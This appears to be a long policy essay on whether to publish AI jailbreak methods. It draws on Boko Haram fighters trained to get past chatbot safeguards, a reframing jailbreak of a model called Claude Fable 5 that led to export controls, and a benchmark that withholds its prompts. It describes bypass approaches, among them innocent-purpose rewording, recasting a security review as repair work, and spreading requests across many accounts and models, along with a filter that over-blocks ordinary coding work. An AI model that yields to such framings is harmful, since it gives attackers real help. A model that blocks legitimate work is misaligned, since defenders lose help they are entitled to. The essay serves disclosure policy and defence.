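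Public tools can still help a defender who has a specific question. An engineer writing for Red Hat (2026) wanted to know whether the platform around an AI agent would stay secure if the model refused nothing. The engineer wrote 15 custom tests for garak, an open-source scanner, and ran 91 hostile prompts against each of three configurations. The published scanner saved a good deal of work, while a list of other people's prompts would have been less useful. With thousands of ordinary tools in circulation, withholding one more achieves little. Withholding makes more sense for an attacker as strong as GPT-Red, which OpenAI keeps apart from the models it releases so that hostile users can't get its abilities.

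Cox herself published something in this last category in May 2026. *AI Red Teaming Has A Subspace Solution* (Cox, 2026) sets out a systematic way to test AI systems, offers it free to defenders, and adds: "This is of course also an adversarial tool." Her reason was that she had privately warned the heads of AI security companies for more than a year and they had ignored her. Bugtraq's supporters said the same about software vendors in the 1990s. It is a fair reason, and a red team whose private reports go unanswered could also use it to justify posting prompts.

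## Boko Haram: prompting skills taught in private

Boko Haram fighters in northeastern Nigeria learned their prompts from visiting instructors, whereas the hackers Google caught in early 2025 had copied theirs from the internet. The fighters' case therefore tests the premise that attackers learn such methods whether or not anyone publishes them. Boko Haram is a jihadist movement with two rival factions: Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP), which is part of the Islamic State network, and a group known by the initials JAS. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* reports that the conflict has killed about 43,000 people and displaced 3.1 million.

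The account comes from Antonia Juelich, a specialist in technology and terrorism, whose study *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI* came out at Cambridge University on 10 July 2026. The title quotes a former commander. Before the study, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026), most of what experts knew about jihadist groups' use of AI came from traces in forums and Telegram channels, which suggested that the groups used it largely for propaganda. Juelich had worked on Boko Haram for almost a decade, long enough for some former members to agree to talk to her.

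### Fifty-seven interviews

Juelich held 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* gives the fullest summary of the interviews. The interviewees described using six chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek) to plan attacks, troubleshoot weapons and review what had gone wrong.

Some of the fighters' requests would have looked harmless enough to pass any safeguard. In eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, a former ISWAP member recalls that fighters had seen motorcycles jump in a film and asked AI how to do it so they could cross the army's trenches. Fighters also asked about explosives, and safeguards are meant to block such requests. Juelich told AFP that jihadists could already consult the internet and experienced commanders. Chatbots also gave them step-by-step instructions and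 let them ask specific questions.

HSToday notes that Juelich did not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities, claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible, or test whether the same methods would defeat the latest safeguards.

Interviews of this kind have other weaknesses. A fighter who credits AI with a better-run attack can't easily tell whether the improvement came from the chatbot's advice or from another year of experience. People who leave an armed group and then talk to a researcher may differ from those who stay. According to ADF Magazine, the interviewees included mid-level commanders and technical specialists, the people most likely to have had access to AI. Their accounts can therefore show that organised use existed, but not how common it was.

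The interviews also relied on memory, and published accounts disagree about how far back people had to remember. The Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the interviews to 2025 and 2026. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) puts most of them in 2023 and 2024, and France 24 puts the latest in mid-2025. Some of these dates may be those of the events rather than the interviews, since eNCA reports that the AI use took place in 2023 and 2024, with one account reaching 2025. If the Washington Examiner is right, some people were describing lessons they had attended two or three years earlier. They are unlikely to have forgotten that foreigners came with a projector, but they could easily have forgotten exactly what the foreigners taught, the detail that matters most for deciding whether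 to publish.

Still, the main story is credible. Members of two rival factions described similar arrangements, and Graig Klein, who studies terrorism at Leiden University, told France 24 that the interviews supported what he had begun to find in his own research.

### From Islamic State to the camps

Islamic State operatives began training ISWAP in about 2023, both online and in person at several locations, according to ASIS International. HSToday reports repeated visits until 2025, including one session for about 30 to 50 leaders and selected fighters. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, more cautiously describes the trainers as "likely" members of the Islamic State network. A former commander told Juelich that he first saw OpenAI's logo at one of these sessions.

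The trainers supplied laptops with privacy and encryption software, set up accounts and provided paid subscriptions to several chatbots. They showed commanders how to write prompts and get past safeguards. Afterwards, users could ask the trainers for help when a model refused a request.

Both factions then set up dedicated units. ASIS International puts their size at five to 20 people, while Dominican Republic Post's *‘Just ask Grok’* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera article, mentions a JAS unit of 23 working in a solar-powered room. Ordinary fighters generally could not use the chatbots themselves, so they sent their questions to a commander or the unit, which put them to the chatbots and passed back the answers. A faction organised this way doesn't lose the skill when one member dies or defects.

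JAS got its training from different jihadist contacts than ISWAP did. Juelich also argues that similar training has probably reached other Islamic State affiliates. This is an inference from the organisation's usual practice of spreading technical skills across its branches, and former members of two Nigerian factions could not have confirmed it.

These units make it harder to count attackers in the first section's model, where c is the share of able attackers who would know a method without publication. Counting individuals suits attackers who act alone, but in Boko Haram a few trained people could answer questions for a whole faction, so once they knew a method, the faction effectively had it. Not publishing the method would then protect nobody from that faction, though it might still keep the method from a lone attacker with no unit to ask.

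### Sharing among supporters

Supporters of Islamic State had been trying chatbots on their own before the reported training began. *Technology Evolves the Tactics*, from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, records a user of an Islamic State-run server who reported trying ChatGPT on 6 December 2022, less than a week after its release. The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET, 2025) dates the first widespread use of AI on TechHaven, a pro-Islamic State server, to March 2024. In April 2025 a media group that supports Islamic State shared its own guide there to AI tools and their security and privacy risks.

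Islamic State's Afghan branch has published similar advice. According to Small Wars Journal's *ISIS-K and AI* (2026), the branch's English-language magazine told supporters to use chatbots for research and propaganda but not to give them information that could expose the user, a basic precaution that any employer might also recommend to staff.

Dominican Republic Post reports that researchers from Tech Against Terrorism, a watchdog that works with the United Nations, got into a pro-Islamic State technical forum and found supporters teaching one another how to get past safeguards. A GNET analysis from June 2026, which DW quotes, describes extremists sharing prompts in messaging channels and splitting the cost of subscriptions. It also describes extremists learning about AI from cybercriminals, who have had a commercial reason to collect such methods.

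So a method can spread widely among attackers without any researcher publishing it. Defenders can sometimes learn of it too, as Tech Against Terrorism did, because a forum that admits strangers will eventually admit people who are monitoring it. Training in a camp is much harder to observe. It began in about 2023, and the public learned the details only in July 2026, after one researcher had spent years winning people's trust. Companies or intelligence agencies may have known earlier, but a small developer deciding how to train its filter would not have. When attackers teach each other in private and researchers stay silent, defenders can be left unaware of methods that attackers already know.

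### How much skill it took

Many of the requests, such as how to repair a vehicle or plan a delivery, needed no special skill, because a chatbot will answer them without being tricked. For people who had never seen OpenAI's logo, the most valuable lesson may have been that such tools existed and would answer questions about almost anything. In Chen and Bao's trial, training similarly made law students more likely to use the model at all.

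Requests that safeguards should block are a better test. Former members told Juelich that chatbots sometimes refused, but that trained users could usually get around the refusals. "Boys that have received extensive training bypass the restrictions," one former commander said. It is unclear how much of that training they needed.

Tech Against Terrorism has since measured how current models respond to people who make little or no effort to get around a refusal. For its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, it sent almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist use cases to 27 leading models, each as a single request with no follow-up. The models fully refused 57% of the time. In another 15% of cases, they began by refusing but then supplied the material. Around a third of all responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. If no full refusal counted as help, roughly three quarters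 of the remaining responses gave such help.

Rewording helped, but less than the trainers' effort might suggest. DW reports that 32% of responses were usable overall, and 42% were usable when the same request came with a more innocent purpose attached, a simple change that needs no technical knowledge. The overall figure probably includes the reworded requests, so the effect of rewording was probably somewhat larger than ten points. Even so, most of the requests that worked after rewording would probably have worked without it, and a person who knew no technique had about one chance in three of getting a usable response on the first try.

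Subscribing to several chatbots could have helped more than clever wording. If each of six chatbots gave a usable answer 32% of the time, independently of the others, asking all six would produce at least one 90% of the time (1 − 0.68⁶). The real figure is surely lower, because models tend to refuse the same requests. But the calculation shows why Juelich worries about the weakest provider. "We are only as strong as the weakest one," she told the Washington Examiner. Much of the success that former members attributed to skill may have come from the trainers' money and accounts.

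Two of the benchmark's models took no skill to get past because someone had already removed their safeguards. These open-weight models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Tech Against Terrorism points out that the tools for removing safeguards are free and that nobody can recall the altered models. *Guardrails Under Test*, which reports the benchmark's pilot run, distinguishes between whether a model complies with a terrorist's request and whether it is capable of giving useful help. A model without safeguards can comply with every request on a subject and still be of little use if its training covered that subject poorly.

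The benchmark may also understate what an organised group can do, because a single request gives the attacker no chance to respond to a refusal. Red teams have begun testing longer exchanges. GNET (2026) describes an exercise in which the AI safety-testing company Alice played a lone individual seeking help with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats. Its testers used conversation and persuasion but no technical jailbreaks. The exercise is closer to an attack by an untrained person than to one by Boko Haram's units, which also had coaching and spare accounts. Juelich wants companies to test against groups that "share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back".

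None of these test results can be applied directly to the camps. The fighters mostly used models from 2023 and 2024, which had different safeguards and less knowledge. The benchmark's average also combines strict and lax models, so it can't show how any of the six chatbots the fighters named would have responded.

### The companies' replies

OpenAI told the Washington Examiner that its rules ban terrorist activity and that it designs its systems to refuse requests about building weapons. When it detects misuse, it can disable an account, block related accounts and work with law enforcement. Anthropic pointed to automated safeguards, threat-intelligence teams and outside partners, and added that no company could counter these threats alone. In the newspaper's account, neither company said whether it had noticed Boko Haram's accounts. If either had, at least one defender already knew what the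 fighters were doing and would have learned less from a publication.

AI companies also told The New York Times that their safeguards had improved significantly since 2024. ASIS International calls this debatable and cites a study in which the Future of Life Institute found that major AI firms' safety commitments had mostly eroded since 2025. But a company can weaken its commitments while its models get better at refusing. The benchmark is more relevant, and a third of responses is a poor result for 2026. It can't show whether the safeguards have improved, though, without results for 2024 models on the same test.

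### Where did the trainers learn?

The simplest reading of the case is that secrecy would have achieved nothing. Boko Haram's commanders learned their methods from teachers who came to them, supplied everything they needed and answered questions afterwards, not from a research paper. If a researcher in London had kept quiet about a jailbreak in 2023, that would not have delayed the lessons, provided that the teachers had got the method from somewhere else.

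But the need for teachers can also be an argument against publication. Islamic State repeatedly sent people into a war zone to pass on this knowledge. Organisations seldom do that for something everyone can pick up alone, so the skill was probably scarce in the camps. A clear public guide might have made some of those trips unnecessary and reached groups that had no contacts in Islamic State. Such groups fall into Shevlane and Dafoe's Goldilocks zone.

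One weakness of this second argument is that a great deal was already public. General prompting guides were free in 2023, as were the jailbreak collections that Piet and colleagues later drew on, yet the trainers still came. Either the fighters did not know about this material, they could not use it, or they needed the laptops, accounts and personal help more than the instructions. In each case, one more guide would have made little difference to them. The assumption in the first section's model that publication reaches every able attacker was plainly wrong for men who had never heard of OpenAI. It may have held for the trainers, who presumably had better internet access.

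They may have worked out the methods by trial and error, as the early user of the Islamic State server could have done. They would then have had what Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession, and the case would support the premise that attackers will learn the methods even if nobody publishes them. Or they may have read the methods in a public post and taken them to Nigeria. The lessons in the camp would have looked the same, but publication would have indirectly helped the attackers.

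This difference has a large effect in the model. Suppose 60 of 100 able attackers belong to groups with a trainer, and the other 40 would never find the method alone. If the trainers discovered it themselves, c is 0.6, and publication lowers harm if it leads to a defence that stops more than 40% of all attacks in time. If the trainers took it from a publication and nobody would have discovered it otherwise, c is zero. No defence could then make the original publication worthwhile on security grounds, because without that publication there would have been no attacks of this kind.

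In GNET's June analysis, the knowledge came from cybercriminals, but that leaves open where the criminals learned it. Another possible source is the public posts of hobbyists who trade jailbreaks for fun. If the trainers learned from those posts, publication helped the attackers, but security researchers could have done little to prevent it by withholding their own work.

Juelich's interviewees were the trainers' pupils, and may never have known where their teachers got the material. Better evidence would be slides, notes or saved chats from a seized laptop, which could be compared with public collections. The dates would show which came first, and long identical passages would point to copying, since two people who discover a trick separately rarely phrase it alike. If the companies can still identify the accounts, their logs might show whether the first successful prompt was entered complete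 or came after dozens of failed variations. If the group's methods stopped working in the same week that developers blocked a published jailbreak, that would also suggest copying.

These records, where they exist, are split between companies, which hold the logs, and soldiers and intelligence agencies, who hold any captured laptops. Rebecca Hersman, a national security expert, has proposed a centre where cleared officials and company representatives could combine such information without publishing details that might help an attacker. Hersman wants it mainly to assess threats, but its staff could also trace a few of the trainers' methods back to their source. A short public statement of how many of those methods began as public posts would be enough for a researcher deciding whether to publish a new one, and it would not have to reveal any prompts.

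## Claude Fable 5: a prompting method that led to export controls

The prompting method that led to Anthropic's strongest public model going offline in June 2026 came from researchers at Amazon, who reported it privately. Anthropic and the US government then disagreed about how dangerous the method was, and the dispute led Anthropic to propose a scale for rating jailbreaks.

### Release, report and shutdown

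Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing received it, for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards in the month before the launch. CyberScoop reported Anthropic's statement that 1,000 hours of red teaming had found no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Testers had still got past the safeguards in some cases. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's documentation that the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak within hours and extended it to longer automated tasks within days.

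Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed, drawn mostly from unnamed sources. On Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials to share a report on how its researchers had jailbroken the new model. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon CEO Andy Jassy also spoke by phone with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

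The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying unsuccessfully to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source on Anthropic's side said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", and offered no details. Both accounts could be true if nobody mentioned national security in the morning talks. At about 5:30 p.m. the White House sent a letter imposing export controls, and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5.

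The controls barred Anthropic from providing either model to any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government had never used such powers against an AI model before, according to CNAS.

The government's reasons are known mostly second-hand. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner". An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar Mythos had set. Another source, familiar with the government's thinking, accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said the government would never have imposed the controls if the company had paused access or fixed the problem instead of dismissing it as isolated. Senator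 Mark Warner, quoted in CyberScoop, asked whether objective security concerns or something else lay behind the decision, given the administration's open hostility to Anthropic.

Amazon has said very little. Its spokesperson told Axios that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. This is hard to reconcile with Axios' report that Amazon made the call. Amazon's role is even harder to explain because it is a major investor in Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *‘Fix this code’*, found it unclear why Amazon had tested the safeguards or when it first contacted Anthropic.

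### What the method unlocked

Anthropic gave the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing software flaws. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris explains that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but cooperated when the researchers presented the job as ordinary repair work. They then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test the patches.

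A model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and testing a patch often requires triggering the flaw in the unpatched version. An attacker can therefore use the output of legitimate repair work to locate flaws to exploit. Anthropic says that in one case the model produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic maintained from the start that the bypass was minor. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials in calls that it was narrow and not a full jailbreak, according to an earlier Fortune report (2026). CNAS reports that Anthropic also said it had seen only "verbal evidence", although it had a written paper to give Moussouris. Anthropic may have been referring only to what the government supplied.

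Anthropic later ran the same tasks on other models and found that many less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All of the models it tested, at least eight, down to Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the single exploit demonstration. On this evidence, an attacker who used the Amazon method on Fable 5 could have got the same help from a cheaper model.

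Anthropic had a strong interest in that result, but others made similar claims. Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised an open letter that about 100 security professionals had signed by 15 June. According to Kahn, the signatories argued that several other models could review code in much the same way and that taking the best tools away from defenders was dangerous. They knew the other models well, but Moussouris acknowledged that they had not read the Amazon report. She had read it and reached the same conclusion. She has told The Atlantic that Anthropic does not pay her, according to Willison (2026).

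All this evidence concerns what Fable 5 produced in Amazon's tests. The official who spoke of the bar set by Mythos was worried about what the model could produce, which those tests did not establish. Amazon's researchers used known flaws, so it is unsurprising that other models could find them too. On harder code, the same method might have let Fable 5 find flaws that Opus 4.8 could not, or the safeguards might have stopped it. Finding out would require trying the method on flaws that only a Mythos model had found. Anthropic had a large stock of unpublished flaws from its earlier Mythos work, but its account of the episode includes no such test.

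### The new filter and who pays for it

On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new filter. Anthropic says the filter blocks the method in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, it notifies the user and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Tom's Hardware reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the new safeguards and the old ones, which the government had treated as a threat to national security, were "extraordinarily strong".

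The 99% figure applies only to the specific technique that Amazon reported, so it doesn't show how well the filter handles reworded versions. An outside test offers some reassurance about more serious attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety organisation FAR.AI, reports that Fable 5 withstood every attack the testers ran, and that they found no universal jailbreak below an estimated cost of $14,000.

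Anthropic sorts security requests into four groups to decide what the filter should block. It aims to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware. Until it has better ways to limit access to people it trusts, it also aims to block high-risk dual-use work, such as penetration testing, writing exploits, and finding flaws that other widely available models would miss. Debugging and repairing simple or already known flaws count as benign. Low-risk dual-use work falls between the benign and high-risk groups and includes searches for flaws that other tools can also find. Anthropic would prefer to allow this work but blocks a large fraction of it as a "safety margin", so that fewer dangerous requests get through. The margin was already wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon method got past the filter only for requests within this margin.

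Anthropic concedes that the new filter blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though it gives no figure. Even a small error rate can affect a lot of people, because most people who ask a model to fix code are honest. As a hypothetical example, one coding request in 10,000 might come from an attacker, and a filter might block 99% of those requests but also 1% of the honest ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 hostile ones and 9,999 honest ones, or about 100 honest requests for every hostile one.

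Moussouris had warned in June that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without weakening the model for defence. She was too pessimistic about a fix, since Anthropic did block the method, but right that it would weaken the model for defence. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she points out that routine coding and debugging are the daily work of defence, and that most organisations will never qualify for access to Mythos. She expects other US developers to adopt oversensitive filters too, to avoid being singled out for controls. Attackers can meanwhile use foreign and open-weight models, which the controls did not cover. The filter also affects people writing about jailbreaks. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes using Fable 5 to look for recent research on the subject and having the filter send the request to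 Opus 4.8.

The switch to Opus 4.8 reduces the filter's harm to defenders. If Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws, as Anthropic's tests showed for the ones in Amazon's report, a defender with an ordinary bug loses little but time. In that case, an attacker with an ordinary bug also loses little, so the filter adds little security. The filter does the most harm to defenders who chose Fable 5 for a difficult bug because weaker models had failed, since it switches them to a model they may already have tried.

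### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In June the government, Amazon and Anthropic had no shared way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version when Fable 5 returned. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale (CJS) has five bands, which are informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each band is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes.

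| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the method takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Public tools or weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused |
| Breadth | How many targets or kinds of attack it works on | A single flaw | Many targets and kinds of attack |
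| Ease of weaponization | The effort and prompting skill needed to turn the method into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | One or two attempts |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the method | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | Public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The scale treats knowledge of hacking and knowledge of prompting separately. Capability gain depends on how much hacking expertise the model's output replaces, so it is lower when an expert has to sort through many false alarms. Heelan's search, which produced about 50 false alarms for each real flaw, would score lower for this reason. Prompting skill counts under ease of weaponization, which assumes that the attacker already has the recipe.

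The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional band. Adding makes sense if the points work like logarithms, and Anthropic does call the scale "logarithmic in spirit". If each extra point multiplies the danger, adding scores is the same as multiplying the quantities behind them:

log(G × B × E × D) = log G + log B + log E + log D,

where G is capability gain, B breadth, E ease and D discoverability. Anthropic does not write the scale this way, but the formula helps to explain its most important rule, that a score of zero for capability gain ends the scoring and puts the finding in CJS-0.

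If G is zero, the product is zero whatever the other three are. A sum of points can't express this, because zero has no logarithm, so without a special rule a useless jailbreak could still earn many points on the other three axes. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's examples, a textbook attack on databases that any beginner's tutorial explains. It is easy to find and use, but it gets CJS-0 because a jailbroken model adds nothing. At the other end, a publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4. The other axes don't need a special rule for zero, because a method with a breadth score of zero still works on one flaw, and a method that takes months to discover can still be discovered.

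An assessor may raise the provisional band but may not lower it. Anthropic says an assessor might raise it if, for example, a single output is dangerous enough by itself, developers have no quick remedy, or the jailbreak could combine with other unfixed problems. A method that reveals one devastating flaw in widely used software would score zero for breadth, so the total could understate the danger. The rule against lowering the band also stops a company from using its discretion to play down a finding, which matters because the government complained in June that Anthropic had dismissed the report.

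The floor applies only when a finding scores zero on the first axis, capability gain. Anthropic's tests imply that the Amazon method had no capability gain, which would make it CJS-0. An assessor who thought the method might reach harder flaws could give it one point, and then the other axes would count too. Because the method worked on more than one flaw, took little prompting skill and was in the headlines within days, that one point could move the finding well up the scale. The June dispute was about whether the method added any capability, so the scale would have made the disagreement clearer without settling it.

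### Log4Shell, then and now

Anthropic illustrates the first axis with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used free logging component that let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. The flaw became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines a model jailbroken into finding it. In December 2021, assuming no other tool could find the flaw, the capability gain would have been large and the jailbreak severe. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same model behavior provides no capability gain and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

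This is a sensible way to measure what one more jailbreak adds. It also means that a rating can go out of date. A researcher could keep a prompt private while only one model can produce a certain kind of exploit, then publish it once ordinary tools can produce it too.

But the rating can go back up, because capability gain depends on both the method and the model. A prompt that extracts nothing new from this year's model may extract a great deal from next year's. The public DeepSeek jailbreak, for example, outlived the model it was written for. If a researcher publishes a method because it scores zero today, it may still work on future models unless their developers train them to resist it.

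The comparison to other models also has a problem. If two companies release equally capable models in the same week, and one prompt makes both write a new kind of exploit, each company can point to the other's model as a widely available tool and rate its own jailbreak at zero. Shevlane and Dafoe rejected much the same excuse from researchers who expected somebody else to publish anyway. An assessor could avoid the problem by measuring both models against the tools available before either came out.

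### What the scale implies for publication

A jailbreak method gets the full score for discoverability if it is published and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Publication can therefore push a jailbreak into a higher severity band even though the model hasn't changed. This seems right, since more attackers can then use it, but it also creates an awkward incentive to publish. Anthropic intends to match its response to the severity, and for the worst jailbreaks it promises to begin deploying countermeasures as soon as it confirms how severe they are. A researcher who thinks the company is neglecting a private report could raise the jailbreak's rating by posting the method online. Bugtraq's supporters used publicity to pressure software vendors in much the same way.

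Publishing a method makes no difference if it is already easy to find. Anyone who uses Fable 5 to repair programs could have come across Amazon's method by accident, so it probably deserved a high discoverability score before anybody wrote about it. The timing was also unusually safe, because Moussouris described the method in public while Fable 5 was offline, and the new filter was in place when the model came back. That meant no attack on Fable 5 could happen between publication and defence, the gap called w in the first section's model. People could try the same request on other models in the meantime, but according to Anthropic's tests, they could have got the same results from those models anyway.

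None of the four axes measures what defenders learn. Suppose one jailbreak reveals a weakness that no developer knew about, another is one of many variants of an old trick, and both give attackers the same capability with the same ease. They get the same rating, even though publishing the first would warn every company with a similar model and publishing the second would warn almost nobody. A high rating can show a researcher that publication would be dangerous, but not whether it would leave anyone better protected, which the researcher also needs to know.

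Anthropic designed the scale to decide how urgently to respond, and the company does consider defenders in its rules for the filter. The post that introduces the scale argues that defenders usually gain more than attackers from responsible reports of flaws, and it allows searches for flaws that other models could also find. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, similarly expects its members to weigh the benefits to defenders when they manage cyber risks. The companies are therefore familiar with the idea, and could add a defensive score next to the severity band. The two should stay separate, because a single number would let a large benefit to defenders hide a large danger.

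CNAS proposed a different set of axes four days before Anthropic's first outline. Two of them, how widely a jailbreak works and how dangerous its output is, resemble Anthropic's. A third, depth, separates jailbreaks that work in a single exchange from those that last through a long automated task. The last, diffusion, is the most useful for deciding what to publish because it distinguishes a published technique from a published prompt. Anthropic's scale gives the highest discoverability score to any public technique, so it doesn't distinguish a description from exact wording, a difference that mattered in the dispute between Cox and Miessler.

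### Who should do the rating?

Anthropic has a large interest in the answer. It lost its two newest models for more than two weeks over a finding that its own scale would rate at zero, based on its own tests. This interest makes Anthropic a poor judge of capability gain in its own models, the one score that can end the assessment. It doesn't make the scale wrong, and most of the rules would be reasonable whoever had proposed them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that developers listen to people who bring them jailbreaks but contest the severity. A scale that the developer fills in gives both sides better vocabulary for that argument but still lets the developer decide the severity.

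Resilient Cyber also objects to a scale owned by the companies it rates. Its author would prefer that the scale belong to a group such as OWASP, a security non-profit that already has a draft system for scoring AI flaws. The author has an interest too, as a founding member of the project developing that system, though Anthropic and several government agencies also take part in it.

The larger criticism draws on experience with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10 and was Anthropic's model for its proposal. For years the US government set repair deadlines by CVSS scores. Resilient Cyber cites research finding that choosing which flaws to fix by severity alone reduces risk no better than choosing at random, because the score leaves out whether anyone is exploiting the flaw and whether the affected machine is exposed. The US cybersecurity agency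 CISA has since replaced those deadlines with a method that includes such factors.

A jailbreak rating could fail in the same way. The CJS scale has no axis for what the model can access, although the same prompt might be a nuisance in a shop's customer-service chatbot and an emergency in an agent that can change a company's live systems. Companies that deploy the model would have to account for this themselves, and Resilient Cyber expects that most won't, as most didn't with CVSS.

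CNAS wants the government to do the rating. Under its plan, CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each attack, test it on models from across the industry and authorise public disclosure. Government testers could check capability gain without relying on the developer's word, and that kind of check was badly needed in June. But they would also have power over publication, and the administration was hardly neutral in the June dispute. A source quoted by Axios and relayed by Kahn said part of the trouble was that officials regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat". Researchers will have little reason to trust the government's ratings if officials choose reviewers by their politics.

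The companies have since taken the idea further. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed a CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which is close to three of Anthropic's axes. A common scale would make it less likely that every developer invents its own. But the forum's members build the models, so its backing does not remove the conflict of interest. An outside tester would still have to measure the capability gain, ideally on flaws the developer did not choose.

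## The MLCommons benchmark: publishing results but not the prompts

MLCommons is a non-profit consortium that makes standard tests for AI and has members in industry, academia and government. In October 2026 it released a benchmark of how well models withstand jailbreaks, and chose to publish the results but not the prompts. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) explains at length how the test works, but outsiders can't rerun it from that description.

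### A gap of 7.57 points

Maple and colleagues chose 264 harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven hazards such as violent crime, hate and defamation. To see how jailbreaks changed each model's responses, they sent the requests to eight open-weight models in plain form, then again after rewriting them with known jailbreaks. They implemented twelve jailbreaks but excluded one from the analysis because a flaw in the automated judge affected it. The judge, a group of language models, marked a response as unsafe if it treated the harmful act as acceptable or gave practical help with it.

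Unsafe responses rose from 11.08% on plain requests to 18.65% under attack, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The three models with at most 31 billion parameters had a mean gap of about 21 points, which implies a mean gap of about zero for the five larger ones if every model counts equally. Three of the eight models (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests.

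Those three models may have recognised the form of a jailbreak and refused, or they may have failed to understand the rewritten request. The judge may also have missed harmful content in an oddly formatted answer. Maple and colleagues can't yet tell these explanations apart. A model that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak would also refuse a harmless request written the same way. MLCommons may test for this separately in future. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a safety index that already credits models for answering harmless requests as well as refusing harmful ones.

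### What is public and what is not

MLCommons decided separately what to publish about the results, the attacks and the judge. Authorised auditors and trusted researchers may see the material in the last column under controlled conditions.

| | Public | Authorised reviewers only |
|---|---|---|
| Results | Each named model's overall grade and gap; results by hazard and by type of attack, averaged over all models | Each model's results by hazard and by type of attack |
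| Attacks | A classification of jailbreaks into eight categories; how MLCommons chose and tuned the attacks | Which attacks it used, their settings and code, and the rewritten prompts |
| Judge | Its stages, scoring rules and error rates | The models inside it, their instructions and thresholds |
| Records | Summary figures | Every prompt and response, with human labels and scores |

MLCommons named the models in this release, whereas it posted results for the trial version of October 2025 under labels such as "De-Identified System 11". Developers had 14 days' notice before publication. They could have kept a model's name out only if its licence prohibited benchmarking, and none of the licences did.

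MLCommons also left out closed models, partly to keep the prompts secret, since the models' owners could have kept copies, and partly because the owners' terms of service may forbid such attacks. The first full version therefore has no results for ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, although MLCommons plans to add closed systems later.

### Reasons for withholding

Anyone can copy a finished attack prompt, so publishing the prompts would make misuse easier. Publishing the results also carries some risk. Maple and colleagues, citing the June 2026 MLCommons article *The patch model is breaking*, warn that attackers can use findings meant for developers to learn which systems are weak and which kinds of attack work.

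The risk lasts longer with open-weight models, because their developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Those copies stay vulnerable to a published technique unless whoever runs them adds a filter.

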